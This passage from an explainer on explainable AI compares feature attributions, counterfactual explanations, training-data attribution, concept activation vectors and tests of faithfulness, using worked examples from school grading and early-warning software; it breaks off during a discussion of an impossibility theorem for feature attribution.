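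Baselines are especially awkward for images. Developers often use an all-black picture to represent missing information, but the formula multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so black pixels get no credit even when the network uses them to recognise a black cat. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) compares several alternatives and finds that each has built-in assumptions. A blurred copy of the picture, for instance, avoids the problem with black pixels but measures only the contribution of the detail that blurring removes.

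### One student, three correct answers

The calculations so far give three different attributions for the student's score of 0.80.

| Method | Comparison | Attendance | Quiz marks | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | A student with neither problem | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Gradient | A small change to this student's record | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Shapley values | A student with only low attendance | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

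All of them are correct. This student scored 0.70 more than a student with no problems. The values 0.30 and 0.40 divide that difference between the two problems, and each includes half the effect of their combination.

The gradient's values, 0.40 for attendance and 0.50 for quiz marks, measure how sensitive the score is to each feature when the other is held fixed. Because the formula is linear in each feature, they also equal the drops from fixing one problem alone. Fixing attendance would lower the score by 0.40, to 0.40, and fixing quiz marks would lower it by 0.50, to 0.30. These drops add up to more than the 0.70 drop from fixing both, because each includes the full 0.20 that the formula adds when both problems are present.

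The values 0 and 0.50 explain why this student scored higher than another student who also misses lessons. Attendance gets the 0 because both students have the same attendance, so it cannot account for the difference in their scores. A teacher running a group for frequently absent students might find this explanation the most useful of the three, but the zero is not evidence that the system ignores attendance.

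Sarpong and Commey make a similar point with a model that just multiplies two inputs, and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They want researchers to report those assumptions along with the numbers. Schools could reasonably ask the same of vendors, starting with the baseline.

### Heatmaps and attention

An attribution for an image is usually shown as a heatmap, which colours each part of the picture by how much it contributed to the prediction. The number for each part can come from LIME, from gradients, or from covering one patch at a time and measuring how the output changes. The popular method Grad-CAM uses one of the network's last layers, where each group of neurons detects a pattern and produces a map of where it appears in the image. Grad-CAM weights each map by its average gradient, adds the maps together, discards negative totals and stretches the coarse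 result to the size of the picture. The heatmap shows which areas contributed to the prediction but not which features within them mattered, so a bright patch over a dog's head could mean the ears, the fur or the collar. It is also hard to tell by eye whether a heatmap is correct. Sundararajan and colleagues found that their heatmap for a cabbage butterfly also highlighted the leaf, which is not necessarily a mistake because a network can easily learn that these butterflies sit on leaves.

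For text, many researchers hoped to use the network's own attention weights as a heatmap. Most language models are transformers, a type of network that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each layer, calculates attention weights that set how much each token draws on the others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how these weights, which are easy to display, led to many visualisations and then to a dispute in 2019 over whether attention explains anything. Critics showed that quite different attention weights can produce nearly the same prediction, so a model's weights may not be the reason for its output. Others replied that attention can be one plausible explanation without being the only one. Also, after the first layer each token's position already holds information from other tokens, so a large weight on "however" may have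 little to do with that word. A method called attention rollout multiplies the weights through all the layers to allow for this mixing, but it still leaves out the rest of the network's calculations.

### Features that go together

Long essays are often better, since students with more to say write more. Suppose grading software gives 1 to long essays and 0 to short ones, regardless of quality. Suppose also that half of the essays are long, and that every long essay is good and every short one is poor. A long, good essay gets 1, while the average score is 0.5. How should an attribution divide the extra 0.5 between length and quality?

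If the method fills in missing features at random from all the essays, length gets 0.5 and quality gets 0. If it fills them in only from essays that match the known features, length and quality get 0.25 each, even though the software never looks at quality. This happens because every good essay in the pile is long, so knowing that an essay is good is enough to predict a grade of 1. The numbers come from an abstract example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019), which concludes that random replacement is correct. The original SHAP paper defines the method using matching replacement, but suggests random replacement as an approximation because it is easier to compute.

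SHAP as originally defined can hide discrimination. Merrick and Taly imagine a removal company whose software recommends all the men who apply and none of the women. In their data, most of the men and none of the women are good at lifting. When a strong man is recommended, SHAP divides the credit equally between his being male and his being good at lifting. A regulator might well conclude that the decision was partly legitimate. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the method can also make a model appear to use a forbidden feature that it ignores.

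Random replacement tests the software on combinations that hardly ever occur, such as a two-line essay with a fully developed argument, and a network's output for an essay unlike any in its training data may be close to arbitrary. Some researchers therefore prefer matching replacement when features depend on each other. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) explains that this is harder to calculate because it requires an estimate of how the features vary together. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tries to get that estimate from models already trained on many other tables of data.

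Random replacement is the safer choice for checking what grading software uses, because it never assigns credit to a feature the software doesn't use. But Abu-Rasheed and Roddeck warn that treating features as independent can also mislead when they are closely related, like the quality of an argument and the evidence for it. Related features can split the credit so that each looks unimportant. *groupShapley* (2021) addresses this by scoring them as a group. If the software relies on word count, paragraph count and sentence count, one score for "length" is more informative than three small ones.

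### Long texts and language models

Schools that grade essays with a chatbot usually use a paid online service. The company keeps the model's weights, so the school can't use methods that rely on gradients. Methods that alter the input still work but quickly become expensive. According to Rawal and colleagues, SHAP by default needs 500 extra calls to the model for each prediction, and LIME needs 5,000. To explain 200 essay grades, a school would pay for 100,000 calls with SHAP or a million with LIME. Many services also return only a verdict, such as pass or fail, which seldom changes when a few words are deleted.

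Rawal and colleagues propose an alternative, Rule of Thumb, that needs no extra calls to the model. It takes a collection of texts that the model has already judged and learns a number for each token, so that their sum predicts the verdict. During training it hides random tokens, so it learns to make reasonable guesses from partial information. They used it to highlight the words that predicted whether a language model would accept a CV for an IT job, and the passages in long court judgments that predicted whether another model would reject an appeal.

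People had separately marked the important passages in the judgments. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with their markings and 0.5 is chance, Rule of Thumb scored 0.77, SHAP 0.74, integrated gradients 0.65 and LIME 0.62. These scores are evidence of plausibility but do not establish faithfulness, since the model may have relied on passages that no lawyer would consider important.

Rule of Thumb also differs from SHAP by identifying inputs that help an observer guess the verdict, even if changing those inputs would not change it. If strong essays tend to have good spelling, Rule of Thumb could highlight spelling even if the grader ignores it. In a model of diabetes risk, the two methods gave opposite results for one patient's age, which lowered the predicted risk according to Rule of Thumb and raised it according to SHAP.

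Other recent methods trace a chatbot's answer to the documents it was given. A long document has too many combinations of passages to score them all, so *TracLLM* (2025) divides the text into groups, scores the groups with Shapley values, keeps the highest-scoring ones and divides them again. It includes a proof that, under simplified assumptions about how passages lead to an answer, a group containing a decisive passage always scores above zero. Under those assumptions, the search will not lose that passage if it keeps enough groups at each stage.

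*TokenShapley* (2025) works with single tokens, comparing the network's internal numbers for each word of the answer with those for each word of the document. It uses a simple nearest-neighbour model, for which exact Shapley values are quick to compute, as a stand-in for the chatbot. The values are therefore not necessarily exact for the chatbot itself.

A chatbot may also be able to answer from its training, without the document. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adapts several methods to distinguish these answers from ones that depend on the document. Its version of TokenShapley adds up the positive token scores in each of k segments and counts a segment as a source if it has at least 1/k of the total. Because 1/k is the average share, at least one segment always reaches it. On its own, this rule would therefore identify a source even for an answer that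 came entirely from training.

### Reading an attribution

Suppose the school tells the student that low attendance added 0.30 to the score and low quiz marks added 0.40, and says which baseline it used. This explanation accurately describes the formula, but people can easily read too much into it.

Janzing and colleagues stress that an attribution describes how the inputs affect the program's output, regardless of the relationships outside the computer. A large attribution for absences therefore does not mean that missing lessons causes students to fail. An illness might cause both the absences and the poor marks, in which case a student made to attend every lesson could still fail. Similarly, a large attribution for an essay's length is no evidence that padding the essay would improve it.

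The attribution also does not show that the school was right to use attendance, just as explaining England's exam grades did not justify them. If the absences were for hospital appointments, the 0.30 would be just as accurate, but the student would have good reason to object.

The attribution is also a poor guide to what the student should change. Subtracting the 0.30 for attendance from 0.80 suggests that better attendance would lower the score to 0.50. It would actually fall to 0.40, because the entire extra 0.20 for having both problems would disappear. The attribution also leaves out the school's threshold for a flag and whether the student could realistically attend more often.

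## What do counterfactuals, examples and concepts explain?

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For a flagged student, knowing what would have prevented the flag is often more useful than knowing how the score divides between attendance and quiz marks. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted the same applicant with an income of £45,000.

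Two other kinds of methods explain models in terms other than input features. One searches for the training examples that influenced a prediction. The other tests whether a network responds to a concept people recognise, such as a formal tone.

### The nearest different input

Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the weights. To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed and adjust the input, looking for the x′ that minimises

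λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, y′ is the output the person wanted, and d measures the distance between the altered input x′ and the real input x. The first term penalises outputs far from y′, and the second penalises inputs far from x. The computer raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. Searches that start from different random inputs can end at different counterfactuals, which gives the person several to consider. For a yes-or-no decision, the task is to find the nearest input on the other side of the threshold.

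Which counterfactual is nearest depends on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year results from their race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score. They then looked for changes to each student's data that would produce an average prediction. For one student with a low prediction, three distance measures gave three different counterfactuals.

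| Distance measure | Grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| (The student's real record) | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared differences | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared differences, scaled by standard deviation | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute differences, scaled by median deviation | 2.7 | 34.9 |

The unscaled measure counts one grade point the same as one exam point, although grade averages vary much less, so it produced an impossible grade average of 8.4. Wachter and colleagues suggest starting with the measure that divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a value from the median. Explanations found this way tend to be short because they change few features.

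In one set of examples, the counterfactuals for both black students included being white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. The same network's counterfactuals for white students did not include race. A feature's absence from a counterfactual therefore does not show that the model ignores it.

Counterfactuals work less well for photographs. The nearest image that the classifier labels differently often has changes too slight to see, so the counterfactual is correct but explains nothing to a person. Attackers search for such images in almost the same way to fool classifiers.

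### Two ways to clear the flag

Fixing either problem alone would bring the student's score below the 0.50 threshold, to 0.40 for attendance or 0.30 for quiz marks. The student therefore has two counterfactuals:

- If your attendance had not been low, the school would not have flagged you.
- If your quiz marks had not been low, the school would not have flagged you.

Improving attendance and improving quiz marks are each one change, so a measure that counts changes ranks them equally. Suppose instead that the software divides each squared change by the feature's standard deviation, and that 10 per cent of students have low attendance and 30 per cent have low quiz marks. The distance is then about 3.3 for attendance and 2.2 for quiz marks. The software would recommend better quiz marks only because low quiz marks are more common among the student's classmates. Dividing by the median deviation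 would not work here, because it is zero for any yes-or-no feature that has the same value for more than half the students.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) criticise this kind of scaling in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, because how widely a feature varies in the data does not necessarily reflect how hard it is to change. Attendance may be easy to improve for a student who oversleeps and very hard for one who looks after a sick parent. A school that wanted to recommend the easier change would have to ask about students' lives outside school, so advice meant to respect their autonomy could intrude on their privacy.

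Whoever chooses the counterfactual also gains some power over the person who receives it. A lender could describe the changes that lead to its most profitable loan, and a school under pressure over absences could always recommend better attendance. *Explanation Hacking* (2024) warns of such manipulation and argues that explanations should aim at understanding instead. One remedy is to give people several counterfactuals, or a tool for trying out changes, but Barocas and colleagues point out that enough counterfactuals would reveal the whole model, which vendors are likely to resist. The school has only two features to explain, so it has no good reason to withhold either counterfactual.

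### When following the advice fails

Recourse is what a person can change to get a different decision next time. People cannot change some features, such as their age or last year's attendance. Software can leave these out when it searches for counterfactuals, but the explanation may then omit what mattered most. Barocas and colleagues warn that a rejected applicant could think the result was under their control when it depended largely on race.

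A counterfactual also does not show how to bring about the change, or what else will change with it. Someone who takes a better-paid job to raise their income also resets their length of employment, which the lender may count against them. Side effects can help too. If going to lessons also improved the student's quiz marks, the score would fall to 0.10 instead of 0.40.

Going further than a counterfactual recommends can undo its benefit. A credit model might score people who have been in their job for two to four years higher than those who have stayed longer. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes stating how far each counterfactual holds. In its example, a person with a low predicted income learns that a master's degree and a 32-hour week would change the prediction. According to the card, working longer hours would not undo that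 change, but a different occupation might.

More seriously, a change can improve the prediction without improving what the system is meant to predict. For example, an essay grader trained on past essays, where longer essays were usually better, might give every essay 20 marks, plus 4 for each 100 words and 4 for each well-supported point. If the pass mark is 60, a 700-word essay with two well-supported points would fail with 20 + 28 + 8 = 56. Either another 100 words or another well-supported point at the same length would raise it to 60. Padding would be easier, but it wouldn't improve the essay.

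In the standard terms, used in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025), padding the essay is gaming and strengthening its argument is improvement. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) argued in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* that advice which changes only the decision amounts to advice on fooling the predictor. Their method instead recommends the easiest action likely to make the person qualified, but it needs reliable knowledge of what causes what.

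Real educational tools can have the same weakness. In *iLLuMinaTE* (2024), which compared explanations of predicted course results, one counterfactual explanation named the number of clicks on problems that week as the most important feature, but a student can click more without learning anything. *An effect analysis of the balancing techniques on the counterfactual explanations* (2024) holds that such advice is effective only if students can change the features it names and those features affect the outcome. Researchers have tried counterfactuals on predictions of exam failure and dropout, but *KTCF* (2026) still describes them as relatively underexplored in education.

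Gaming can also make the advice stop working. If many students pad their essays, teachers will not mark those essays any higher, so when the grader is retrained on the teachers' marks, it will give less credit for length. Students who reached 60 by padding will then fail. König and colleagues simulated this with a model, fitted to real data, that predicted college applicants' first-year grades. After retraining, the acceptance rate of applicants who had followed standard counterfactual advice fell by nearly 80 per cent. Advice restricted to the causes of good grades kept working. The simulation was designed to make gaming the easier option, so it shows that such a fall can happen but does not estimate how large the fall usually is.

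There are two main responses. Wachter and colleagues want the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that a person who makes the recommended change gets the promised result even if the model has changed. This protects the student but obliges the school to pass padded essays. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, design the scoring model and its advice together, taking account of how people will respond. In tests on credit data, this reduced the incentive to game the model. It seems the better approach where the causes of success are known, but few schools could say with confidence which of the things they measure are causes.

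Recourse also assumes that the decision was sound, as Huang and Grote (2026) observe in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. A student flagged for missing lessons because of hospital appointments needs the school to reconsider the flag, not advice on attendance.

### Which earlier students shaped the score?

Training-data attribution looks for the past records that most influenced a score. The direct test is to delete one record, retrain the network and see how the score changes. Doing this for each of 10,000 past students would mean retraining the network 10,000 times.

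Influence functions, a technique from statistics that Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result without retraining. If z is one of n training records, removing it changes the score f(x) by approximately

(1/n) ∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇L(z) is the slope of the loss on record z with respect to each weight, and gives the direction in which the weights would move if the record were removed from the training data. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, gives the size of the move, which is small where changing the weights would sharply increase the loss on the other records. ∇f(x) then converts the change in the weights into a change in the student's score.

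The simplest model has one weight and predicts the average past mark for everyone. Suppose five past students averaged 60 and one of them got 40. With half the squared error as the loss, the slope for that student's record is 60 − 40 = 20 and the curvature is 1. The formula estimates that removing the record would raise the prediction by 20/5 = 4, to 64. The other four students average 65, so the estimate is 1 mark too low. This error shrinks as the number of records grows.

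The formula is much harder to apply to large networks because H has a row and a column for every weight. For a network with a million weights, H contains a trillion numbers, and language models have billions of weights. Software therefore uses a rough approximation of H. The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where any small change in the weights would raise the loss, but developers usually stop training large networks before then.

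Approximations published since 2023 have nevertheless made the calculation feasible for large language models. It is less clear how useful the results are. *Under the Influence* (2026) points out that earlier evaluations did not check whether the high-scoring training texts had the relevant property. If a chatbot praises an essay on volcanoes for its structure, the method may return other texts about volcanoes instead of texts that taught the model about structure. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the actual effects of reweighting or filtering the data.

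Influence functions were meant to avoid retraining, but checking their estimates properly requires it. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which traced how language models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours for these checks, or nearly eight months on a single GPU.

Other methods avoid the formula. Barez and colleagues cover tools that match a model's output word for word with its training text, and others that track each example's effect during training. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) adjust the model slightly towards and away from a text it has produced, and see which training texts' losses change most. This method beat earlier ones on measures of influence, but Berdoz and colleagues still call the general task an open problem.

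The choice of method may soon have financial consequences, because one proposed use of data attribution is to pay the owners of training texts. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) finds that any single approach may give an incomplete view, and warns that people acting in bad faith could pick whichever one supports their claim. For now, data attribution is probably most useful for giving developers a shortlist of suspicious training records to inspect. A student would gain little from a list of earlier students' records, and the school could rarely share one without breaching those students' privacy.

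### Concepts defined by examples

Teachers judge essays by qualities such as tone and argument, which do not correspond to particular words. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a way to test whether a network responds to such a quality. They call it Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV. To test whether an essay grader responds to formal tone, a researcher would:

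1. Collect some formal essays and a set of random ones.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the outputs of the neurons in one layer.
3. Train a simple classifier to separate the two sets by drawing a flat boundary between them. The direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the formal essays, is the concept activation vector. It serves as the network's internal feature for formal tone.
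4. Take the essays with top grades and calculate how the score for a top grade would change if the layer's outputs moved slightly in that direction.
5. Report the share of those essays for which the score would rise.

The calculation in step 4 is

S(x) = ∇h(x) · v

where v is the concept activation vector and ∇h(x) is the slope of the score with respect to the layer's outputs for essay x. In a layer of two neurons, with v = (0.6, 0.8) and slopes of 2 and −1, S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. A more formal tone would therefore raise this essay's score. If S is positive for 70 of 100 top-graded essays, the TCAV score is 0.70. A score near 0.5 indicates no consistent effect. The result counts only whether each effect is positive, so a score of 0.95 could come from effects too small to change any grade.

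Kim and colleagues found that well-known image classifiers relied on stripes to recognise zebras, and that one associated aprons with women. They also trained networks on captioned pictures, some with the wrong captions, then tested each network without captions to measure how much it relied on the picture. The TCAV scores closely matched these results. Fifty people shown heatmaps from two of the networks correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

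TCAV can also help experts diagnose errors. A network that graded eye disease in diabetic patients often rated mild cases as moderate. TCAV showed that the network's "mild" grade was sensitive to a type of aneurysm more typical of moderate disease, and a doctor said she would want to tell the model to give that sign less weight.

The examples determine what the concept means, whatever the researcher calls it. When Kim and colleagues defined "CEO" with pictures of chief executives and ranked pictures of stripes by similarity to that concept, pinstripes came first. If all the formal essays in a school's test were also long, the concept's vector might partly represent length, and the school could conclude that the software rewards formality when it rewards length.

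The TCAV score also depends on the random examples. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, note that the same test could give 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. They prove that the variance of the vector is roughly inversely proportional to the number of random examples, so using four times as many halves the typical error. Even with more examples, the score may stay unstable if many inputs have a sensitivity near zero, because a tiny change in the vector can reverse the sign of those sensitivities. Kim and colleagues guard against chance results by repeating the test, typically 500 times, and discarding concepts whose scores do not differ reliably from 0.5.

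Repeating TCAV cannot correct a poor choice of concept examples. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier research in which different example sets for the same concept gave vectors with little in common, and the vector also varied from layer to layer. Anyone who reports a TCAV score should therefore publish the examples with it. Schools that grade essays through a paid online service cannot use TCAV or other methods that rely on gradients.

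### Choosing a kind of explanation

A vendor can call a system explainable if it offers any one of these methods, so a school should ask which question the explanation answers and whether the person receiving it needs that answer.

| Method | Question | Who most needs the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How much did each item in this record contribute, compared with a baseline? | A teacher or auditor checking what the system used |
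| Counterfactual explanation | What change would have led to a different result? | A student who will face the system again |
| Training-data attribution | Which past records led the system to give this result? | A developer looking for bad data, or an owner of training texts |
| Concept activation vectors | Do results of this kind depend on a quality that people recognise? | A subject expert with access to the network |

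## How well do these explanations match the model?

A deep network has no short formula to check an explanation against, and researchers don't already know its reasons, so they test faithfulness indirectly. They do this in three ways, all of which can give misleading results. They delete the features an explanation identifies as important and see whether the output changes. They train a network on a rule they chose, so that they know what a correct explanation looks like. They also replace the network's weights with random numbers and see whether the explanation changes.

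### Deleting the important features

Suppose plagiarism software gives an essay a score of 0.90. The essay contains two copied sentences, but one is enough to add 0.80 to the score, and the second adds nothing more. An odd phrase adds the remaining 0.10. One explanation names the first copied sentence, and another names the odd phrase.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare several deletion tests. Comprehensiveness deletes R, the part that the explanation names, and measures how far the score s falls:

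comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

Sufficiency deletes everything else:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because the model's score depended on the part of the input that the explanation identifies, and low sufficiency, because that part alone should nearly reproduce the score.

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
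| First copied sentence | 0.90 − 0.90 = 0 | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 |
| Odd phrase | 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 | 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80 |

The odd phrase is the better explanation when measured by comprehensiveness, because deleting one copied sentence changes nothing while the other remains, but the copied sentence is far better when measured by sufficiency. Most teachers would prefer the copied sentence as the explanation, but a student who rewrote only the first copied sentence would be surprised to get the same score again.

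For attributions, which give each feature a number, a common test is infidelity. The tester changes the input by various amounts I, uses the attributions φ to predict how far the score will fall, and averages the squared errors:

infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

How well an explanation matches the model depends on which changes the tester makes. For the student with an early-warning score of 0.80, the gradient gave 0.40 for attendance and 0.50 for quiz marks, while the Shapley values were 0.30 and 0.40. Fixing either problem alone lowers the score by exactly the gradient's figure, which is 0.10 more than the Shapley value. Fixing both lowers it by 0.70, which equals the sum of the Shapley values, while the gradient's figures add up to 0.90.

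Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these three tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Tests of language models' written explanations can also conflict. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) reports that two faithfulness tests gave opposite results about 48 per cent of the time on one set of questions.

Deleting part of an input can create an unrealistic one, such as a photograph full of grey holes, and the model's score may fall because of that rather than because the deleted part mattered. To address this, Hooker and colleagues proposed Remove and Retrain (ROAR), which deletes the supposedly important features from the data, trains the network again and measures how much accuracy it loses. But this requires access to the data and the training process, which a school that buys software rarely has. It also tests a new network, not the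 original. If late assignments carry the same information as attendance, the retrained network may lose no accuracy without attendance, even if the original relied on it entirely.

### Planting a known rule

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, paired small photographs side by side. One photograph in each pair showed an acorn, an espresso, a banana, an ice cream or a gondola, and the other showed something from a second list, such as a baboon or a payphone. The correct label was always the object from the first list, so a correct heatmap for an espresso next to a baboon should highlight the espresso.

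The two methods tested were the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation, which produces cleaner heatmaps by setting negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network. Both highlighted the right photograph in the examples given.

A network may not follow the rule planted for it. This network was right about 77 per cent of the time, so if a heatmap had highlighted the baboon, either the heatmap or the network could have been wrong. There was much less room for doubt in a simpler task with digits and shapes, where the networks reached 99 per cent. But a method that finds one clean rule in a simple task may still fail on a network that has learned thousands of small regularities from ordinary data, where nobody knows the correct heatmap.

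### Randomising the weights

If an explanation method gives much the same heatmap for a trained network as for one with random weights, the heatmap can hardly be showing what the network learned from training. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the weights of trained image classifiers layer by layer, from the output back to the input, and made new heatmaps at each stage.

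Randomizing the network's weights greatly changed the heatmaps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM. The heatmaps from Guided Backpropagation, and from its combination with Grad-CAM, barely changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a network.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several rounds of randomisation, so the heatmap still looked convincing and people judging it by eye would have missed the change in the attributions. The signs of the attributions were scrambled, and the rank correlation between the old and new attributions (1 for the same order, 0 for no relationship) fell to about zero almost at once. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later reran the test and also found a correlation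 near zero after randomising only the last layer.

Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. On new pictures, these networks did no better than chance. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant, which an observer could easily mistake for a sensible explanation.

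Many researchers concluded that Guided Backpropagation was useless for explaining models because it produced similar heatmaps for trained and random networks. Yona and Greenfeld replied that the choice of pictures could have caused the similarity. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so even a random network will mostly respond to it, and two similar heatmaps may both be correct. When they trained a network to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing, its Guided Backpropagation heatmaps differed clearly from those of a random network.

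Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. The test gives higher scores to heatmaps that change more, so a heatmap of random noise can get an excellent score despite being uninformative. Gradients in ReLU networks are also rather noisy, which helps them pass.

Randomising the later layers also leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, later layers can't either, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Some networks also have connections that carry signals around a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised a layer in one such network, its scores for 1,000 kinds of object remained clearly correlated with the original scores, so a faithful explanation should have stayed similar too. When they instead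 covered parts of the pictures with blurred patches, Guided Backpropagation predicted the effect on the output better than the plain gradient or integrated gradients did.

The 2018 observations still hold, but they no longer justify ranking the methods. A heatmap that stays the same for every network and task is useless as an explanation. If it changes, it has passed only a minimal test, while a heatmap that stays similar needs further examination.

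### How often methods disagree

With no agreed test of faithfulness, practitioners often run several methods and compare the results. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. It bothered them when the methods named different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed, since LIME and SHAP use different scales.

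Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. Suppose one method lists attendance, quiz marks and late assignments as a student's top three features, while another lists quiz marks, attendance and age. Their *feature agreement* is 2/3, because two of the three features match. Their *rank agreement* is 0, because neither is in the same position on both lists. The other measures compare signs or the order of all the features.

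They applied the measures to six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets. One neural network, trained to reproduce the risk labels from COMPAS, the tool used in American courts, had only seven features to rank. Yet 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants, meaning that features ranked near the top by one method tended to be ranked near the bottom by the other. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs matched on fewer than one in ten of the top-ranked words.

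Agreement between methods varied widely. On photographs, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored large patches. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of slightly altered copies of a picture, had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels. Methods tended to disagree more about neural networks than about simpler models.

In a separate study, practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. When they thought the two disagreed, they chose SHAP over the alternative about two-thirds of the time. In 86 per cent of all responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or admitted they had no way to decide. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), who approach the question from European law in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, also know of no established way to resolve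 a conflict, though they accept that agreement between methods can be some evidence of correctness.

Explanations can disagree without any of them being wrong. The three attributions for the flagged student were all correct, and differed because they answered different questions. Agreement can also be misleading, since two methods with the same baseline may share its faults. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree about them more often. This is not obviously a solution, because users would still have to find out whether the more consistent explanations were faithful.

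### Five methods on five online courses

A school will usually get whichever explanation method the vendor has built in, and the best-known comparison in education suggests that this choice matters a great deal. Swamy, Krco and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Explainers*, trained neural networks to predict who would pass each of five online courses at a Swiss university. The networks used 42 weekly measures of student behaviour, such as time spent on problems and the share of videos watched.

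Swamy and colleagues then used five methods to explain the predictions for 100 students from each course, half of whom had passed. One was LIME and two were versions of SHAP. The other two, DiCE and CEM, look for changed versions of a student's record, like the counterfactuals described earlier. To compare the methods, they converted every result into importance scores between 0 and 1.

On a chart that placed similar sets of scores close together, the results clustered by method rather than by course. LIME's explanation for a signal-processing course was closer to its explanation for a course on African cities than to SHAP's explanation for the same signal-processing course. For that course, LIME gave all the importance to a few kinds of behaviour in the second half, while CEM also picked out behaviour in the first week. A teacher deciding when to step in could get quite different advice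 from LIME and CEM.

Some of this difference comes from the conversion. Counterfactuals are not meant to measure importance, and the scores left out whether a feature helped or hurt the student. But the conversion can't account for all of the difference, because LIME and SHAP both produce attributions, yet LIME was further from SHAP than DiCE was.

To see which methods were right, the researchers used the signal-processing course's list of prerequisites. Week 5 built on week 4, and all three methods they checked gave some importance to what students had done in week 4. Week 9 built on weeks 5 and 6, but LIME's results did not reflect this, and its highest scores went to behaviour in week 9 itself. This is weak evidence against LIME, because a network may be able to predict a week-9 assignment from that week's behaviour alone. LIME's explanation would then be faithful to the network even though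 it does not match the prerequisites.

### The impossibility theorem

Better software cannot remove all of these difficulties. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that SHAP, integrated gradients and any similar method can fail to beat random guessing when people use them to infer how a model behaves. The theorem makes two assumptions about the method and one about the models:

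- *Completeness*, the property called efficiency for Shapley values: Σφᵢ = f(x) − E[f(x′)], where E averages over the baseline.
- *Linearity*, which includes the additivity of Shapley values: when models add up, so do their attributions.
- *Richness*: the possible models include ones that behave in opposite ways near the input x but have the same outputs at x and at the baseline.

Neural networks easily satisfy the last condition, and two neurons are enough to show why. Imagine two essay graders that look only at length, where z is the number of words in hundreds:

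f(z) = 10 × max(0, z)

g(z) = 20 × max(0, z) − 30 × max(0, z − 4)

Two hypothetical essay graders mark only on length. The first adds 10 marks for every 100 words. The second adds 20 marks per 100 words up to 400 words, then takes off 10 marks for every 100 words after that. Both give an empty essay 0 and a 600-word essay 60. Completeness requires the attributions to add up to the difference between these two marks, so length, the only feature, gets an attribution of 60 for both graders. But adding 100 words to the 600-word essay would raise its mark to 70 with the first grader and lower it to 50 with the second.

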